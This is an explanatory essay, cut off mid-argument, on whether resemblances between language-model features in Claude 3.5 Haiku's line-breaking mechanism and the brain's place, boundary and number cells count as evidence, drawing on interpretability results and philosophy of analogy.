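# Do resemblances between language-model features and the brain's perception, place and number cells count as evidence?

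## The model features and brain cells being compared

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its developers choose the training procedure, but they don't write the methods the network learns. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover those methods from the numbers inside the network. Some of their findings resemble findings in neuroscience. Certain model features are active only at certain positions in a line of text, much as certain cells in a rat's brain fire only at certain places in a room. Some representations of number in models become less precise as the numbers get larger, as they do in the brains of humans and other animals.

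Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, published *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues) in October 2025, and an archival version followed in January 2026. The paper studies how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku determines where to break a line in fixed-width text. It compares parts of the mechanism to place cells, boundary cells and the brain's representation of number, and describes the model's first stages as a kind of perception. Whether these resemblances count as evidence depends on what is being compared, and model features and brain cells are quite different sorts of thing.

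### From text to layers

A language model receives text as integers rather than letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each one with an integer. The model then looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each integer. Tokens don't come with character counts, so a model has to compute how full a line is from the identities of the tokens in it.

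Nearly all current language models are transformers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, describe the transformer as a stack of layers that read from and write to a shared channel, the residual stream. This is the vector that the transformer keeps for each token, and every layer adds its output to it. A standard layer does so in two steps. If h stands for the vectors that enter the layer, the layer first computes

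h′ = h + Attention(h)

and then passes on

h′ + MLP(h′).

Each step only adds to the residual stream, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the initial lookup vectors and everything the layers have added so far, apart from some rescaling. Researchers can therefore ask what each component contributed.

In the attention step, several attention heads work in parallel to move information between tokens. Each head computes a query, a key and a value from each token's vector. It multiplies one token's query with the keys of the others, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and uses those weights to add up the values. In models that generate text, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then transforms each token's vector separately. A quantity such as "characters since the last line break" depends on several tokens at once, so attention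 heads must do at least part of the computation.

"Early layers" are the layers nearest the input, with no agreed depth at which they end. In the line-breaking paper, Gurnee and colleagues use the phrase mainly for the first two layers, where the character count takes shape. They examined the final line-break decision at about 90 per cent of the model's depth.

### Why a feature is a direction

The obvious counterpart of a brain cell would be an artificial neuron, a single unit in the MLP, and interpretability researchers started there. But *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single units tend to respond to several unrelated kinds of input. Neuroscientists have found the same in many biological neurons, so brain cells are less neatly specialized than the names of their types suggest. The usual explanation for the mixed responses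 in models is superposition, in which a model represents more things than it has dimensions, so they have to share units. Barez and colleagues point out that this remains a hypothesis, since units with mixed responses can arise even when there are enough units for each thing to have its own.

Nothing in the architecture gives the individual coordinates of the residual stream a special status. One could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and have a model that computes the same thing with different numbers in each coordinate. The rotation preserves how directions are arranged relative to one another. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in a model's activations (the numbers it computes on a given input) that tend to be active for one kind of input. If φ is the direction and h the activation vector, the dot product φ · h measures roughly how strongly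 the feature is present.

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four meanings of "feature" in the field: a single neuron, a direction, an element of a learned dictionary, or a node in a circuit. Barez and colleagues also allow curved structures, and they require that changing a feature change the model's behaviour. The features that Gurnee and colleagues compare with place cells are dictionary elements, each with a direction.

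A place cell is a physical cell with a membrane and a location in the brain, and it exists whether or not anyone records from it. A language-model feature is instead a pattern across many numbers, which may be on different chips at different times, and researchers know of it through a statistical fit.

### Dictionaries, probes and interventions

The fit in question is usually a sparse dictionary. Researchers run a large amount of text through the model, record the activations, and train a small second network on them. Its first half, the encoder, turns an activation vector h into a much longer list of strengths z, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, multiplies each strength by a fixed direction and adds up the results. In the classic version, the sparse autoencoder, training minimises

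‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁,

where the columns of D are the directions. The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises having many features active at once, with λ setting the balance. Afterwards researchers look at the inputs on which each feature is most active and try to say what they have in common. A crosscoder is a variant that can reconstruct several layers together. Gurnee and colleagues used one with ten million features, of which ten turned out to track the character count.

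The dictionary is attractive mainly because researchers don't have to specify which features to look for, but it has well-known weaknesses. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers replaced activations inside GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million elements. The model then predicted text about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. Barez and colleagues add that two dictionaries trained on the same data from different random starting points can contain substantially different features.

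Sparse dictionary learning grew out of a proposal in neuroscience that brains represent the world with few elements active at a time. In the 1990s, Bruno Olshausen and David Field found that sparse decompositions of natural images resembled the responses of cells in the primary visual cortex. The method is designed to return selective, rarely active elements, so some of the likeness between its output and selective brain cells could come from the method itself. This possibility needs checking case by case.

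With a linear probe, the researcher instead picks a quantity in advance, such as the number of characters in the line so far, and fits a linear formula that predicts it from the activations. If the formula predicts well, the activations contain that information in an accessible form. But the researcher has to guess the right quantity. Gurnee and colleagues began with probes and made little progress because they were probing for a mixture of variables that the model represents separately. They knew what to probe for only after the dictionary had revealed separate features for position and line width.

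Neither tool shows that the model uses what the researcher has found. Showing that requires a causal intervention, in which the researcher changes or deletes part of the activations and checks whether the output changes. In ablation, the researcher removes a component, for instance by setting it to zero. In patching, the researcher swaps in the value that the component takes on some other input and checks whether the model now behaves as if it had received that input. Gurnee and colleagues did both with the character count. Neuroscientists also intervene, using lesions and electrical or optical stimulation, but they can seldom set the activity of a whole population of neurons to a chosen value without affecting anything else. Barez and colleagues warn that even an intervention with a clear result can confirm one pathway and miss others that do the same job.

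### Tuning curves and the three kinds of cell

Neuroscientists characterise a neuron by its tuning curve, which *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding* defines as a plot of the neuron's average firing rate against some property of the stimulus. To measure one, an experimenter presents each value of the property many times, counts the electrical spikes the neuron fires each time, and averages the counts. In a worked example from *Integrated open-source software for multiscale electrophysiology*, visual stimuli move in eight directions, and the neuron fires most for one of them. The range of values to which a neuron responds is its receptive field.

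According to the article on tuning curves, it is contested whether a neuron "stands for" the value at the peak of its curve. A cell may be most informative about values away from that peak, because neighbouring stimuli are often easiest to tell apart on the slopes, where a small change in the stimulus makes a large change in firing.

The same procedure works for a model feature. One averages the feature's activation over all tokens that share a value, such as those that end at the fortieth character of their line, and plots the averages. The resulting curves can look just like those of neurons. For a neuron, though, averaging smooths out noise in its responses to the same stimulus. A model's activation on a given text is essentially the same on every run, so the average is over different texts that share a character count.

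Place cells are neurons in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is important for memory and navigation. Each fires when the animal is in a particular location and is mostly quiet elsewhere. Different cells fire in different locations, so together they cover the space the animal moves in. On a narrow track, they fire in sequence, and their firing rates plotted against position form a row of overlapping bumps.

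Boundary cells fire when an animal is at or near a wall or edge. Neuroscientists distinguish border cells, which fire along the edge, from boundary vector cells, which fire when a boundary lies at a set distance and direction from the animal.

Each number neuron responds most to one number of items. A neuron tuned to three dots fires less for two or four and hardly at all for eight. Some studies use written numerals instead of groups of objects. Neurons tuned to larger numbers tend to have wider receptive fields, an effect called dilation.

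Perception, place and number cells are all named for what they fire in response to. The names don't describe how the cells come to fire that way or what the rest of the brain does with the signal.

### Three separate claims

Gurnee and colleagues present the biological parallels more or less together, but these are three separate claims, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the others.

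Interpretability researchers often describe the early layers as "detokenizing" text, or putting tokens back together into meaningful units. Gurnee and colleagues find it more evocative to speak of perception, and write that the beginning of the model is "really responsible for *seeing* the input", much as the early layers of an image model pick out simple visual patterns. Calling the word evocative is a weak claim, but the abstract of the archival version, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2026), states that language models can perceive visual properties of text. How strong that claim is depends on what perception requires, which measuring features can't settle alone. Both wordings describe how a system extracts information from its input, and neither implies that the model has experiences.

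The comparison with place and boundary cells concerns what each feature or cell responds to. The paper likens features that track the character count to place cells on a one-dimensional track, and features that become active as the end of the line approaches to boundary cells. In both the model and the brain, a family of elements with overlapping receptive fields covers a continuous quantity. The paper makes the same comparison with curve detectors in image models, which respond to curves at particular orientations, so the pattern is evidently not peculiar to navigation. The paper's description of boundary cells doesn't quite match its citation. It describes them as active at specific distances from walls, which fits boundary vector cells, but the study it cites, by Trygve Solstad and colleagues (2008), is about how the entorhinal cortex represents borders.

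The comparison with number concerns how the receptive fields change in width. Features for later positions in the line are active over wider ranges of characters, and Gurnee and colleagues say that this mirrors the dilation of number representations in the brain. They do not name number neurons specifically. This is the easiest of the three claims to make quantitative, since one can measure how fast the fields widen in the model and in the brain and compare the rates.

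The place-cell comparison and the number comparison use the same ten features. The first is based on the features' tuning curves forming a row of bumps, and the second on those bumps getting wider, so it would be a mistake to count the two comparisons as independent discoveries of something brain-like in the model.

Gurnee and colleagues are fairly careful about the comparison. They say in their introduction that the representations are in some ways quite similar to the biological ones and in others unique to the constraints of the residual stream. They later concede that "the analogies are not perfect", though they don't list the imperfections at that point. They also expect closer collaboration between neuroscience and interpretability to bring conceptual benefits. They could be right even if the resemblances have a mundane explanation, because a method from one field can work in the other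 even when the mechanisms differ.

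## How Claude 3.5 Haiku counts characters in a line

Language models train on many documents with lines of limited width, such as source code, email archives, scanned articles and court rulings. These often break each line at the last word that fits, so a model that predicts the text has to predict the line breaks too. Unlike a person, who can look at the page, a model has to work out from the tokens how many characters the line already holds, how wide the lines are, and how long the next word will be. Even very small models can do this given enough earlier lines.

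Gurnee and colleagues trace the computation on one sentence, about engineers who choose a chemical element. The lines are at most 50 characters wide. The unfinished last line, "element with atomic number 13, also called", has 42 characters, which leaves 8. The next word is "aluminum", which needs 9 with the space before it, so the right prediction is a line break. In a second version, the atomic number is 50 and the next word is "tin", which needs 4 characters and fits. The count is 42 in both versions, so the model can't use the count alone to decide whether to break the line. The text doesn't state the limit of 50 either. Each earlier line break shows only that the last word fitted and that the next one would not have.

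The researchers began with an attribution graph, a diagram of which features excite or inhibit which others as the model processes one prompt. In it, features for the position in the current line and features for the width of the previous line both feed into features for the distance to the limit. These distance features and features for the expected next word together activate features that make a line break more probable.

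A graph describes a single prompt, so the researchers also needed a larger set of texts with known character counts. They took varied prose, removed all the line breaks, and inserted new ones at the last word boundary before a fixed width. The widths ranged from 15 to 150 characters in steps of five. For every width, Haiku predicted the breaks in the right places with high probability by the third line.

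### Ten features and one curve

Two position features are active on the word "called" in the example. One responds when the line holds between about 35 and 55 characters, the other between about 45 and 65. To find the others, Gurnee and colleagues computed a tuning curve against the character count for every feature in the dictionary and picked out the ten that varied strongly and smoothly. Since they selected for smooth profiles, the smoothness of the ten isn't much of a finding. The more informative results are that so few features cover the whole range with overlapping receptive fields, and that dictionaries of three different sizes produced very similar fields. At most counts two of the features are active, and the fields widen towards the end of the line.

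Some of the features depend on more than position, though. Among those active between roughly 20 and 45 characters, the researchers found one that responds in lines of any width, one that responds more strongly in wide lines, and one that responds more strongly close to the limit.

Features that activate one after another in this way could be approximating something continuous. To check, the researchers averaged the residual stream after layer 2 for each count from 1 to 150 and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. Six directions captured 95 per cent of the variance among the 150 averages. Within these directions the averages form a curve, called a feature manifold, with neighbouring counts next to each other. The curve looks like a helix in the first three directions and twists in a more complicated way in the other three.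 When the researchers rebuilt the activations from the ten position features alone, they got nearly the same curve, with slight kinks near the features' directions, so the ten features and the curve are two descriptions of the same representation.

The figure of 95 per cent describes averages. Averaging removes nearly everything that differs between tokens with the same count, including what the words mean, so individual tokens may not lie close to the curve. Probes give a better idea of whether they do. A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 predicted the count with an R² of 0.985, accounting for 98.5 per cent of the variation. The representation can still be curved, because position along the axis of a helix can rise steadily while the points wind around it.

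The researchers also trained 150 logistic probes, one for each count, that together assign a probability to each count. Their root-mean-square error was 5 characters. If counts were spread evenly from 1 to 150, an R² of 0.985 would also correspond to an error of about 5, so the two kinds of probe agree in accuracy. The logistic probes also respond weakly to some counts far from their own, and the researchers attribute this ringing to packing a long curve into few dimensions.

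Haiku gave the line break a probability of 0.79 in the example, even though an error of 5 seems large for a task in which "aluminum" is one character too long for the line. Part of the explanation may be that the count isn't finished after layer 1. In an appendix to the paper, probes trained after layers 0 to 3 show the representation getting sharper with each layer.

### Building the count from token lengths

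The attention heads in layer 0, the model's first layer, start from the tokens' lookup vectors. These vectors already encode each token's length in characters, arranged in a roughly circular pattern for lengths from 1 to 14. The heads have to add these lengths up, which is awkward because a head's attention weights sum to one, so it computes an average rather than a total.

Gurnee and colleagues describe a simple way around this. Suppose that a head gives every token since the last line break the same small weight α, and gives whatever is left to the line break itself. After j tokens the line break has a weight of 1 − αj. If the line break contributes nothing to the output, and every other token contributes a vector in one fixed direction with a size proportional to its length ℓ, then the size of the output is proportional to

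α(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓⱼ),

which is the character count times a constant. The scheme stops working when αj reaches one, so longer lines need several heads that start at different points.

The heads in Haiku use a rougher version of this method. For the first few tokens of a line, a head attends only to the line break. Later it spreads its attention over a window of recent tokens. The share still on the line break indicates how many tokens the line contains, and multiplying that number by the average token length gives a first estimate in characters. The head then corrects the estimate according to whether the tokens in its window are longer or shorter than average.

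The paper follows one head in detail, the second in layer 0. For about four tokens this head attends to the line break, and its output favours character counts from 5 to 20 and suppresses those from 30 to 80. Once none of its attention goes to the line break, the line must contain about eight tokens. At around five characters per token, that makes about 40 characters, which is the count the output then indicates. The output shifts towards counts between 10 and 35 if the tokens in the window have fewer than four characters, and the other way if they have five or more. When only part of the head's attention is on the line break, it blends these outputs in proportion to its attention.

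The other counting heads do the same with different starting points and windows. In the space of the count, the output of each layer-0 head lies almost along a straight ray, and the curve appears only when the outputs are added. The five most important layer-0 heads predict the count with an R² of 0.93. Heads in layer 1 repeat the procedure and can also use the estimate from layer 0. Eleven heads across the two layers reach an R² of 0.97. The researchers left the MLPs out of this account because the attention heads had about four times as much effect on the count.

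So Haiku estimates the character count from the number of tokens and their typical length, and adjusts the estimate in several places, rather than tallying characters one by one. This is consistent with the error of a few characters in the early layers.

### Comparing the count with the line width

Computing how much room is left also requires the line width. A separate set of features on the line-break tokens responds to the number of characters between one break and the next. Haiku seems to compute these widths much as it computes the count for the current line, though partly with different attention heads. Attention can then combine the current count, stored at the current token, with the line width, stored at an earlier line break.

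Gurnee and colleagues found heads that do so and call them boundary heads. Here the current token supplies the query and the line break the key, and attention is stronger where their dot product is larger. Write cᵢ for the vector that represents a count of i and wₖ for the vector that represents a width of k. The part of the dot product that matters here is

(W_Q cᵢ) · (W_K wₖ),

where W_Q and W_K are the matrices with which the head makes queries and keys. In the residual stream itself the vectors for counts and widths are only weakly aligned. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, is highest when i equals k but never gets far above 0.25. After the two matrices it comes close to 1, and it peaks where the width is a little larger than the count. The head therefore attends to the line break when the current line is almost full. In a randomly chosen head from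 the same layer, the researchers found almost no such structure.

The two matrices have, in effect, rotated one curve against the other. The idea is easier to see on a circle. If counts and widths both sat on a circle at angles proportional to their values, rotating the counts by a fixed angle would turn the dot product into

cos(ω(k − i − ε)),

where ω says how fast the angle grows per character and ε is the offset that the rotation produces. This is largest when ε characters remain, whatever the width of the line, so the head that detects the end of a 50-character line can also detect the end of a 120-character one. If the model stored each quantity along a single straight direction, the dot product would only multiply count by width, and the result would keep growing without a peak at any particular distance. The curve in Haiku is more complicated than a circle. Gurnee and colleagues point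 out that most tightly curved paths can't be slid along themselves by a linear map, but this one can, at least approximately.

A curve also makes the counts easier to tell apart. If a model placed 150 counts along a straight line, it would have to either make the vectors for high counts very long or put neighbouring counts so close together that noise would blur them. Bending the line through several dimensions leaves room between neighbours while keeping all the vectors about the same length.

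A single boundary head can't measure the remaining distance, because its response rises to a peak and falls again, so two different distances can produce similar outputs. One head in the paper, for example, produces similar outputs when 5 and 17 characters remain. Haiku uses about three boundary heads in a layer, each with a different offset. The first head's output changes most when 0 to 10 or 15 to 20 characters remain, the second's between 10 and 20, and the third's between 5 and 15. Each output varies almost along a single line. Their sum traces a two-dimensional curve on which the distances are evenly spaced, and two directions account for 92 per cent of its variance. Similar groups of heads appear in several layers.

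When the researchers had found only one boundary head, they correctly predicted from the geometric account that more would be needed to produce a curved output. This is modest evidence for the account.

### Deciding whether the next word fits

About a third of the way through the model, the outputs of the boundary heads activate features that respond as the line approaches its limit. These features do not depend on the length of the next word, so in the example they would be equally active before "tin" and before "aluminum".

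Later features take into account both the space left in the line and the next word. The most influential one in the attribution graph is active when the next word would exceed the line limit. Its two main inputs are a boundary feature and a feature for saying "aluminum", and it makes a line break more likely and "aluminum" less likely. Other features suppress the break when the next word would only just fit.

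To see how the model could combine the two lengths, Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations at about 90 per cent of its depth for every combination of characters remaining, i, and length of the next token, j. The two quantities vary in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so adding them preserves both. If they shared a direction, 8 remaining with 4 needed could look the same as 4 remaining with 8 needed. A linear function can then compute i − j from the sum, and the word fits if the result is at least zero. This means a flat plane separates the cases in which the word fits from those in which it doesn't. With 8 characters left, "tin" (4 characters, including the space before it) falls on one side and "aluminum" (9) on the other.

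On real text, the plane the researchers had found from the averages predicted whether a line break came next with an AUC of 0.91. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen case with a line break gets a higher score than a randomly chosen case without one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Some errors were inevitable, because the plane uses only three dimensions and Haiku may also expect a different next word from the one in the text. The researchers also think this stage contains more than they could see, particularly for words made of several tokens. They found no sign of a general mechanism that takes probability away from every word that is too long and gives it to the line break.

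### What the interventions establish

The evidence so far concerns what the activations contain and what the weights could do with it. In an ablation experiment, Gurnee and colleagues deleted the directions that hold the count from a single early layer and, for comparison, deleted random subspaces of the same size. Deleting the count made the predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break.

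They then changed the count at the end of the "aluminum" sentence. If a is the original activation, μ₄₂ the average activation at a count of 42 and μ_c the average at some other count c, the patched activation is

a − μ₄₂ + μ_c.

They did this for "called" in three neighbouring early layers, and gave the preceding token, "also", a count six lower to keep the two consistent. Patching only the six-dimensional part of the averages was enough to change whether the model broke the line. Ablating and patching the later representation of characters remaining gave corresponding results.

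These experiments make it very unlikely that the probes merely found information the model doesn't use. The ablation shows that line-break predictions depend on these directions, and it can't just have damaged the model in general, because other predictions hardly got worse. The patching shows that changing the count in these directions is enough to change the decision, though it was tested on only one sentence. Neither experiment manipulated the ten features individually or tested whether the shape of the curve matters, as opposed to the information in the subspace. The description of individual counting heads is based mainly on their weights and attention patterns. Some further support comes from an experiment in which the characters "@@" diverted the attention of such heads from the line break and disrupted the prediction.

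The researchers say they don't know how the model handles uncertainty about its own count. They also don't know how it settles on a line width after seeing several lines, for example whether it uses the longest or averages the most recent, or what it does when the width changes within a document. They did not study cases where several next words of different lengths are plausible, words made of several tokens, or special formatting such as LaTeX footnotes and Markdown links.

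### Attempts to reproduce the curve in open models

Anthropic hasn't released the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so outsiders can't repeat these measurements on the same model. They can look for the curve in models with public weights, and several researchers did so in 2026.

*Reproduction of the Anthropic's Counting Manifold* (Sinii, January 2026) announces a result "contrary to the demonstration of Anthropic", but the rest of the sentence is placeholder text. The only result in the draft is a plot of the curve in Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta. A fuller account, *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (Sinii and Balagansky, February 2026), describes the differences from Anthropic's result. Both are informal write-ups posted on the web.

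Sinii and Balagansky wrapped 1,000 web documents at 150 characters and fitted linear probes at every layer of seven models. They then applied principal component analysis at the layer where the probe did best.

| Model | Best layer | R² of the probe | Variance of the averages in three directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5 | 0.791 | 97.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 11 | 0.868 | 93.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5 | 0.852 | 95.3% |
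| Gemma-3-4B | 18 | 0.491 | 98.2% |
| Pythia-410m | 6 | 0.724 | 97.4% |
| Pythia-160m | 3 | 0.744 | 95.4% |
| GPT-2 | 6 | 0.363 | 78.8% |

The results differ from Anthropic's in three ways. The count was never easiest to read in the first two layers, and in two models it was easiest only at layers 11 and 18. The probes were less accurate than the one for Haiku, which had an R² of 0.985. In every model except GPT-2, three directions captured most of the variance, whereas Gurnee and colleagues used six to reach 95 per cent. The helix was usually clean in the first three directions and less consistent in the next three.

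The studies disagree less about layers than they seem to. Gurnee and colleagues report only that the probe was already accurate after layer 1, and their appendix shows the representation still sharpening at layer 3. Sinii and Balagansky read Anthropic's result as a peak in the very early layers. The lower accuracy is harder to interpret, since the models, texts and line widths all differ between the studies.

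The write-up otherwise supports the original. Using publicly available sparse dictionaries, Sinii and Balagansky found features in Llama and Gemma-2 that are active over a limited range of positions. One in Llama peaks at about 62 characters, and the peaks of the twenty most position-sensitive features cover nearly the whole line. However, they did no interventions, which matter because a model can evidently contain the count without making good use of it. The probe does slightly better on Pythia-160m than on Pythia-410m, yet the smaller model predicts only 36.1 per cent of line breaks correctly, compared with 63.8 per cent for the larger one.

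In the full research paper *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) also found the helix, at layer 5 of Llama-3.1-8B, and they did intervene on it. The helix had an R² of 0.86, and three directions held 96.8 per cent of the variance of the averages. On lines of 150 characters, the model's first predicted line break was off by an average of 7.6 characters. Deleting the three directions raised this error to 22.5 characters, while deleting three random directions changed nothing. So line breaking depends on the subspace containing the curve in at least one open model, too.

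The researchers' other results make it less clear that the model uses the helix itself. They also used probes to define a helix, with two directions for the rotation and one for the steady increase. Deleting those three directions had little effect on lines of up to 150 characters, although the probes could read the count from them. Later layers need not use the directions from which a researcher can read a quantity.

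Todd and colleagues then fine-tuned the model so that its representation of the count would match an ideal helix, without training it on line breaks. The average error over all the widths they tested fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. They regard this as support for the account of Gurnee and colleagues. But training the model to store the plain count along one straight direction reduced the error almost as much, to 7.9. And when they patched the cleaner helix from the fine-tuned model into the original, the error fell only to 12.9, so most of the improvement came from changes elsewhere in the activations. These results fit the hypothesis that the model needs the count, and happens to store it on a helix, at least as well as the hypothesis that it needs the helix itself.

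The helix in Llama makes one turn in about 155 characters, close to the 150-character range used to measure it. Over a range of 300, it did not make a second turn in the same three dimensions, and it fit an ideal helix much less well. The length of a turn probably reflects the range of counts analyzed more than a fixed unit in which the model counts.

Neither reproduction examined boundary heads. The closest match for that part of the mechanism comes from *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (2026), in which Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen studied the larger Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model to write sentences of a fixed length that end in a given word, and found a group of components that compares the current position with the target length and estimates how much is left. These components count tokens instead of characters, but the paper reports that their geometry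 follows a pattern found earlier in a frontier model on a different task. It also reports that the same components are at work in other tasks, including some where the model has to infer the target length from context. Gurnee and Ameisen are the lead authors of the Haiku study, so this result extends their account to another model but isn't an independent check of it.

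## When a resemblance is evidence, and for what

The interventions on Claude 3.5 Haiku establish something about the model, but they don't show whether we can learn anything about brains from how it counts characters, or anything more about the model from brains. Either inference requires an argument from analogy, and philosophers of science have long tried to work out when such arguments are justified.

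Paul Bartha describes the basic form of arguments from analogy in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013). One system, the source, resembles another, the target, in certain known respects. The source has some further property, so the target plausibly has that property or a similar one. In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued in this way that there might be life on other planets, because they orbit the sun and get their light from it, as the Earth does, and several have moons. Reid claimed only that the idea was not unreasonable, but John Stuart Mill thought people knew too little about the planets for the similarities to provide much evidence.

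### Which similarities count

In philosophers' terms, the positive analogy is the set of properties that both systems are known to have. For place cells and Haiku's position features, it includes the row of overlapping bumps. The negative analogy is the set of known differences, such as what each is made of and how noisy its responses are. The neutral analogy is whatever researchers know about the source but haven't yet checked in the target. For example, when an animal moves to another room, many of its place cells change where they fire. Whether the position features do anything comparable when the text switches from prose to source code is part of the neutral analogy until someone checks.

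The difference in material between language models and brains doesn't rule out comparing them. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, defines an analogy as a similarity in which the same system of relations holds across sets of elements, whether or not the elements are alike.

A similarity supports a conclusion only if it is relevant to that conclusion, so we can't judge an analogy by counting the similarities and subtracting the differences. Peter Achinstein gives the example of "has the same colour as", said of swans, and "is congruent with", said of line segments, which have the same logical properties. Swans of the same colour often gather in groups, but this gives no support to the conclusion that congruent line segments do, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with why swans flock.

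In *Models and Analogies in Science* (1966), Mary Hesse distinguished an analogy's horizontal relations, the similarities between source and target, from its vertical relations, which connect the properties within each system. She held that a good argument from analogy needs observable similarities, a causal relation in the source between the shared properties and the inferred one, and no known difference between source and target in anything essential to that relation. The analogy between heat and a flowing fluid failed the last condition once physicists found that heat is not conserved, because conservation is central to the theory of fluids.

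Bartha thinks Hesse was broadly right but too strict. Benjamin Franklin, for example, listed twelve properties that lightning shares with laboratory electricity and suggested that metal points would attract lightning too. He had a strong correlation but no known causal connection. In *By Parallel Reasoning* (2010), Bartha therefore sets two requirements. The first, which he calls the prior association, is a clear connection of some kind in the source between the shared properties and the inferred one. The second, the potential for generalization, is that there is reason to think the same connection could hold in the target and no known difference that would break it.

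These conditions separate some arguments about Haiku that might otherwise seem equally good. One such argument is that Haiku has something like a map of the page because its position features look like place cells, which help a rat to navigate. This argument lacks a prior association between navigation and the shared property, a row of overlapping tuning curves. Cells in the visual cortex have such curves for the orientation of edges, and nobody takes those for a map of the surroundings, so the overlap alone is not what connects place cells to navigation.

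Suppose someone argues that wide receptive fields make large numbers hard for a brain to tell apart, and that Haiku's fields also widen, so Haiku should make bigger errors late in a long line. The shared property is relevant here because, other things being equal, a flatter tuning curve changes less from one value to the next, in a network as much as in a brain. The argument is reasonable and its conclusion is easy to check, though it could fail if Haiku compensates for the widening elsewhere.

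A closer resemblance doesn't always make a better argument. Microbes live in frozen Antarctic lakes, which has led some people to think that Mars might have had life. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than the warmer Mars of 3.5 billion years ago did, but part of that resemblance is the cold, which counts against life.

### Whether an analogy can confirm anything

The philosopher John Norton doubts that there is any general logic of analogy. He thinks that whether an argument from analogy works depends on particular facts about its subject. Guest and Martin (2023), in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks*, use his example of melting points. A chemist who has measured the melting point of one sample of an element can generalize to all samples, because elements are uniform. An inference of the same form fails for wax, because waxes are mixtures of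 different substances. Bartha (2020) accepts that there is no universal schema but thinks general criteria are still useful.

A related doubt is that analogies only suggest hypotheses and never confirm them. Nineteenth-century physicists thought atoms were something like tuning forks, so they searched the spectra of elements for harmonics. The idea guided their research for years, but quantum theory later explained spectra in an entirely different way. The doubt also has a technical version, which applies if confirming a hypothesis means raising its probability. Someone who draws an analogy usually knows the similarities already, so the probability they give the hypothesis should already reflect them, and pointing them out again adds no evidence.

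One reply is that analogies help set a hypothesis's starting probability. Many hypotheses are compatible with what is known, and an analogy can single out one as worth testing without confirming it. Bartha discusses a bolder reply in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Dardashti and his co-authors argued in 2017 that experiments on one system can sometimes confirm claims about another that is inaccessible. Their example is a laboratory analogue of a black hole. Their critics answer that nobody knows whether the equations behind the analogue describe real black holes.

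Some claims cover both brains and language models, such as "any system with limited room for a continuous quantity will represent it with overlapping fields." Researchers can test a claim like this directly on Haiku's features, because they are one of the cases it covers. They need an analogy only when they use the model to infer something they haven't observed in the brain, or the other way round. The strength of the evidence depends a good deal on which kind of claim they are making.

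### Five hypotheses

"The model does it like the brain" could mean at least five things. It helps to compare them with the three levels of description that the vision scientist David Marr distinguished in *Vision* (1982). The computational level covers what a system computes and why. The level of representation and algorithm covers the format in which the system holds information and the steps it carries out. The implementation level covers its physical parts. An abacus and a pocket calculator can both add, so they match at the computational level, but they hold numbers in different formats and have different parts.

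| Hypothesis | What it claims | Marr's level | What would support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same variable | Both systems represent the same kind of quantity, such as position along a line | Computational | Tuning curves or probes, with interventions that show that the system uses the quantity |
| Same code | Both hold the quantity in the same format, such as overlapping fields that widen at a certain rate | Representation and algorithm | Measurements of the shape, spacing and width of the fields in both |
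| Same pressure | Both have this code because they face the same demand or limit | Computational, though some limits come from the implementation | Changing the demand or limit and seeing the code change as predicted |
| Same mechanism | Corresponding parts produce and use the code by the same steps | Algorithm, and also implementation if the claim includes the physical parts | Interventions on corresponding parts that have corresponding effects |
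| Same psychological kind | The model's state counts as perception, a sense of number or the like | No single level | Whatever the definition of that kind requires |

Evidence for one of these hypotheses is not automatically evidence for the others. A needle speedometer and a digital one show the same variable in different codes, and two systems can share a code for unrelated reasons. The psychological hypothesis is the hardest to relate to the others. Functionalists, who define mental states by their causes and effects, may accept that two systems share a psychological kind even if their mechanisms differ. Others think the mechanism, or the biology, matters too.

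A rat's place cells respond to where its body is, and Haiku's features respond to the number of characters since a line break. These are the same variable only under an abstract description such as "position along a line". The more abstract the description, the more likely it is to fit both systems, and the less one can infer from the fit.

Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with place cells is mainly about the code, meaning how information is represented. The comparison with number cells is too, although an appeal to efficient coding could make it a claim that models and brains are under a shared pressure. Calling the early layers perceptual raises the question of whether their processing is the same psychological kind as perception.

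Colaço, Poldrack and colleagues argue in *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* that anyone who offers a neural network as a model of the brain should specify which of the network's properties the brain is supposed to share. Nobody thinks that a layer has as many units as a brain area has neurons, so a mismatch in those numbers is no objection to the model. But many researchers do think that successive layers of an image network correspond to successive visual areas. Sexton and Love (2022) tested this by mapping recorded brain activity onto the layers of a network and measuring how well the network could then classify images. Even activity from early visual areas reproduced the network's performance only when they mapped it to a high layer. This result counts against a layer-by-layer correspondence, but not against other resemblances.

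### How much a match should change the odds

How far a resemblance should raise someone's confidence in a hypothesis H depends on how probable the resemblance, E, is if H is true and how probable it is if H is false. In terms of odds, Bayes' theorem reads

P(H | E) / P(not H | E) = [P(H) / P(not H)] × [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)].

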